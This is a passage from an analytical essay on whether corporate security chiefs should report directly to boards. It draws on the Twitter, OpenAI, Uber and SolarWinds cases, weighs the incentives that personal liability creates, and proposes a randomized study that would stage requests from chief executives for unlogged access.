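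If Zatko was right, a different reporting line would probably have helped. A rule that his reports go to the directors unedited would have given them the written account. It would also have been easier for him to insist on this if the board alone could dismiss him. The directors might still have done nothing, but they could not have claimed later that they were not told.

If Twitter was right, the same protection would have kept an ineffective head of security in the job for longer, unless the directors had another way to find out whose account was true.

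### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI, not a security officer, when he shared his 2023 memo about the risk of Chinese espionage with some board members. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that HR had given him a warning for doing so. He also said that when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he learned that the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again.

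OpenAI accused him of leaking. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. The company told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure. It also said that before he joined, it had dealt with the hacking incident he complained about and told the board.

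Aschenbrenner's memo reached the directors without a formal reporting line, so a new channel would have added little. He lacked protection afterwards. By the time OpenAI dismissed him, most of the directors who could have read it in 2023 had left the board after the dispute over Sam Altman.

Making the head of security answer to the board would have helped him only indirectly. He could have taken the memo to an officer with less reason to resent it, who might then have presented the argument as the department's own. A rule requiring a committee to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently warned the board would have been more useful, though the committee might still have approved his dismissal if it thought the document was a serious leak.

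### Joe Sullivan and the 2016 breach

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected.

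Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, knew about the breach. According to the criminal complaint against Sullivan, the two discussed it soon after Sullivan learned of it, and Kalanick wanted to treat it as a bug bounty. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, took over in 2017 and received a summary from Sullivan that left out important facts. Outside lawyers investigating Sullivan's department for the board found out what had happened, and Khosrowshahi disclosed the breach that November.

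In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

A protected job would probably not have changed Sullivan's decision to hide the breach. Nothing in the case suggests that Kalanick forced him to, and Sullivan had a strong reason of his own, since the breach contradicted what the FTC had just heard about Uber's security. Having to report to the board might have made concealment riskier. But he later misled a new chief executive who had no part in the original decision, and he might have misled a board committee too.

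The board learned the truth because it had hired investigators who did not work for Sullivan. Such investigators could have exposed the breach under any reporting line if the board had sent them early enough.

### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian spies hid malicious code in its updates, which went to thousands of customers before the hack became public in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors by publicly claiming good security while internal documents, including Brown's own presentations, described serious weaknesses.

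A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed some fraud claims against Brown to proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped those claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said that it did so at its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025), so security chiefs at other companies cannot assume that the SEC will not pursue them.

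A direct reporting line to a board committee might have let the directors compare Brown's presentations with the company's public claims, and someone could then have corrected the claims. It probably wouldn't have kept out a foreign intelligence service. It also wouldn't necessarily have spared Brown a lawsuit, because the SEC was objecting to what investors had read, regardless of whom he reported to.

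### Personal liability

The prospect of prison can help an officer refuse an order. If an executive asks a security chief to hide a breach from a regulator, the chief can point to Sullivan's conviction and reply that doing so may be a crime. Any successor would face the same risk, just as they would inherit a duty to an outside body.

Liability can also make an officer keep quiet. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that, during the case, security leaders worried the SEC was using honest internal assessments against the people who wrote them. An officer with that fear may mention a weakness in conversation but leave it out of the written report, which would leave a board that relies on such reports less informed.

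The direction of the effect depends on what the law punishes. Suppose an officer discovers a serious failure in their own department. Admitting it brings a penalty F. Hiding it brings no penalty if nobody finds out, but F plus a further penalty C for the concealment if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is p, the officer expects a smaller penalty from hiding the failure whenever p is less than F/(F + C).

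| Penalty for the failure (F) | Penalty for concealing it (C) | Hiding it pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |

An officer therefore has more reason to hide weak security when the punishment for weakness is harsher, and less when the punishment for concealment is harsher. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience and the influence of colleagues. But it suggests that a law should be lenient with an officer who promptly admits a weakness and severe with one who lies about it. Sullivan was convicted for concealment. The SEC's case against Brown also concerned misleading statements, but it alarmed other officers because the evidence included frank internal documents.

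Punishing only the security officer gives the chief executive little reason to behave differently. Kalanick knew about the payment to the hackers, but Sullivan stood trial. A chief executive who decides whether the company pays for an officer's lawyers also gains influence over the officer. The head of security's contract could settle in advance whether the company will pay.

Pressure to stay silent seems fairly common. In a Splunk survey reported in Data Centre Solutions' *CISOs gain influence in the C-suite and boardrooms worldwide*, 21 per cent of CISOs said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. Fifty-nine per cent could imagine circumstances in which they would become whistleblowers, though that is much easier to say in a survey than to do.

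Legal liability would probably not help a security officer whom the chief executive asks to switch off a log, because doing so may break a company rule without breaking any law. The officer would have more legal protection if the company had promised a regulator that it would record every session, because a missing record could then make the company's statements false.

### A study that would do better

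Most of this research concerns financial audits and ordinary breaches, and none of it concerns a leader who wants to use an AI system to gain power. Such a leader might offer much more than a bonus or threaten much more than dismissal. Some people also refuse demands no matter whom they work for, as the two security officers at USAID did. The evidence shows that a reporting line to the board does not reliably make people more candid, but it is too weak to show how much that reporting line would help against a chief executive.

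A better study would test security staff with a request like the one on Saturday night. The boards of perhaps several dozen companies with something dangerous or valuable to protect would agree to take part. Staff would know that exercises might happen during the year. At a random time, the chief executive would call the security desk and ask for unlogged access, giving a believable reason.

Beforehand, researchers would randomly divide the companies into two groups. Staff in one group would receive a written guarantee that only a board committee could discipline them for refusing a request, while the other group would keep its usual arrangement. The researchers would then record whether each officer refused, made a note of the call or told anyone. If half of officers normally refuse and the guarantee raises that to 70 per cent, the study would need about 93 officers in each group to have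 a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice because officers at the same company influence one another.

The study could also distinguish how often companies are breached from how often they notice. Outside testers would stage the same number of harmless break-ins at every company. Because researchers would know the total, they could measure what share the security staff detected, and what share of those were accurately reported to the board.

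There are too few frontier developers for such a study, so most participants would have to come from banks, cloud companies and similar businesses. Staff who suspected they were in an exercise might also refuse more readily than they would in real life. The hardest problem would be recruiting chief executives, because those willing to let staff practise refusing them are probably the least likely to punish a refusal. An insurer or regulator could reduce this bias by requiring every company it covers to run the exercise.
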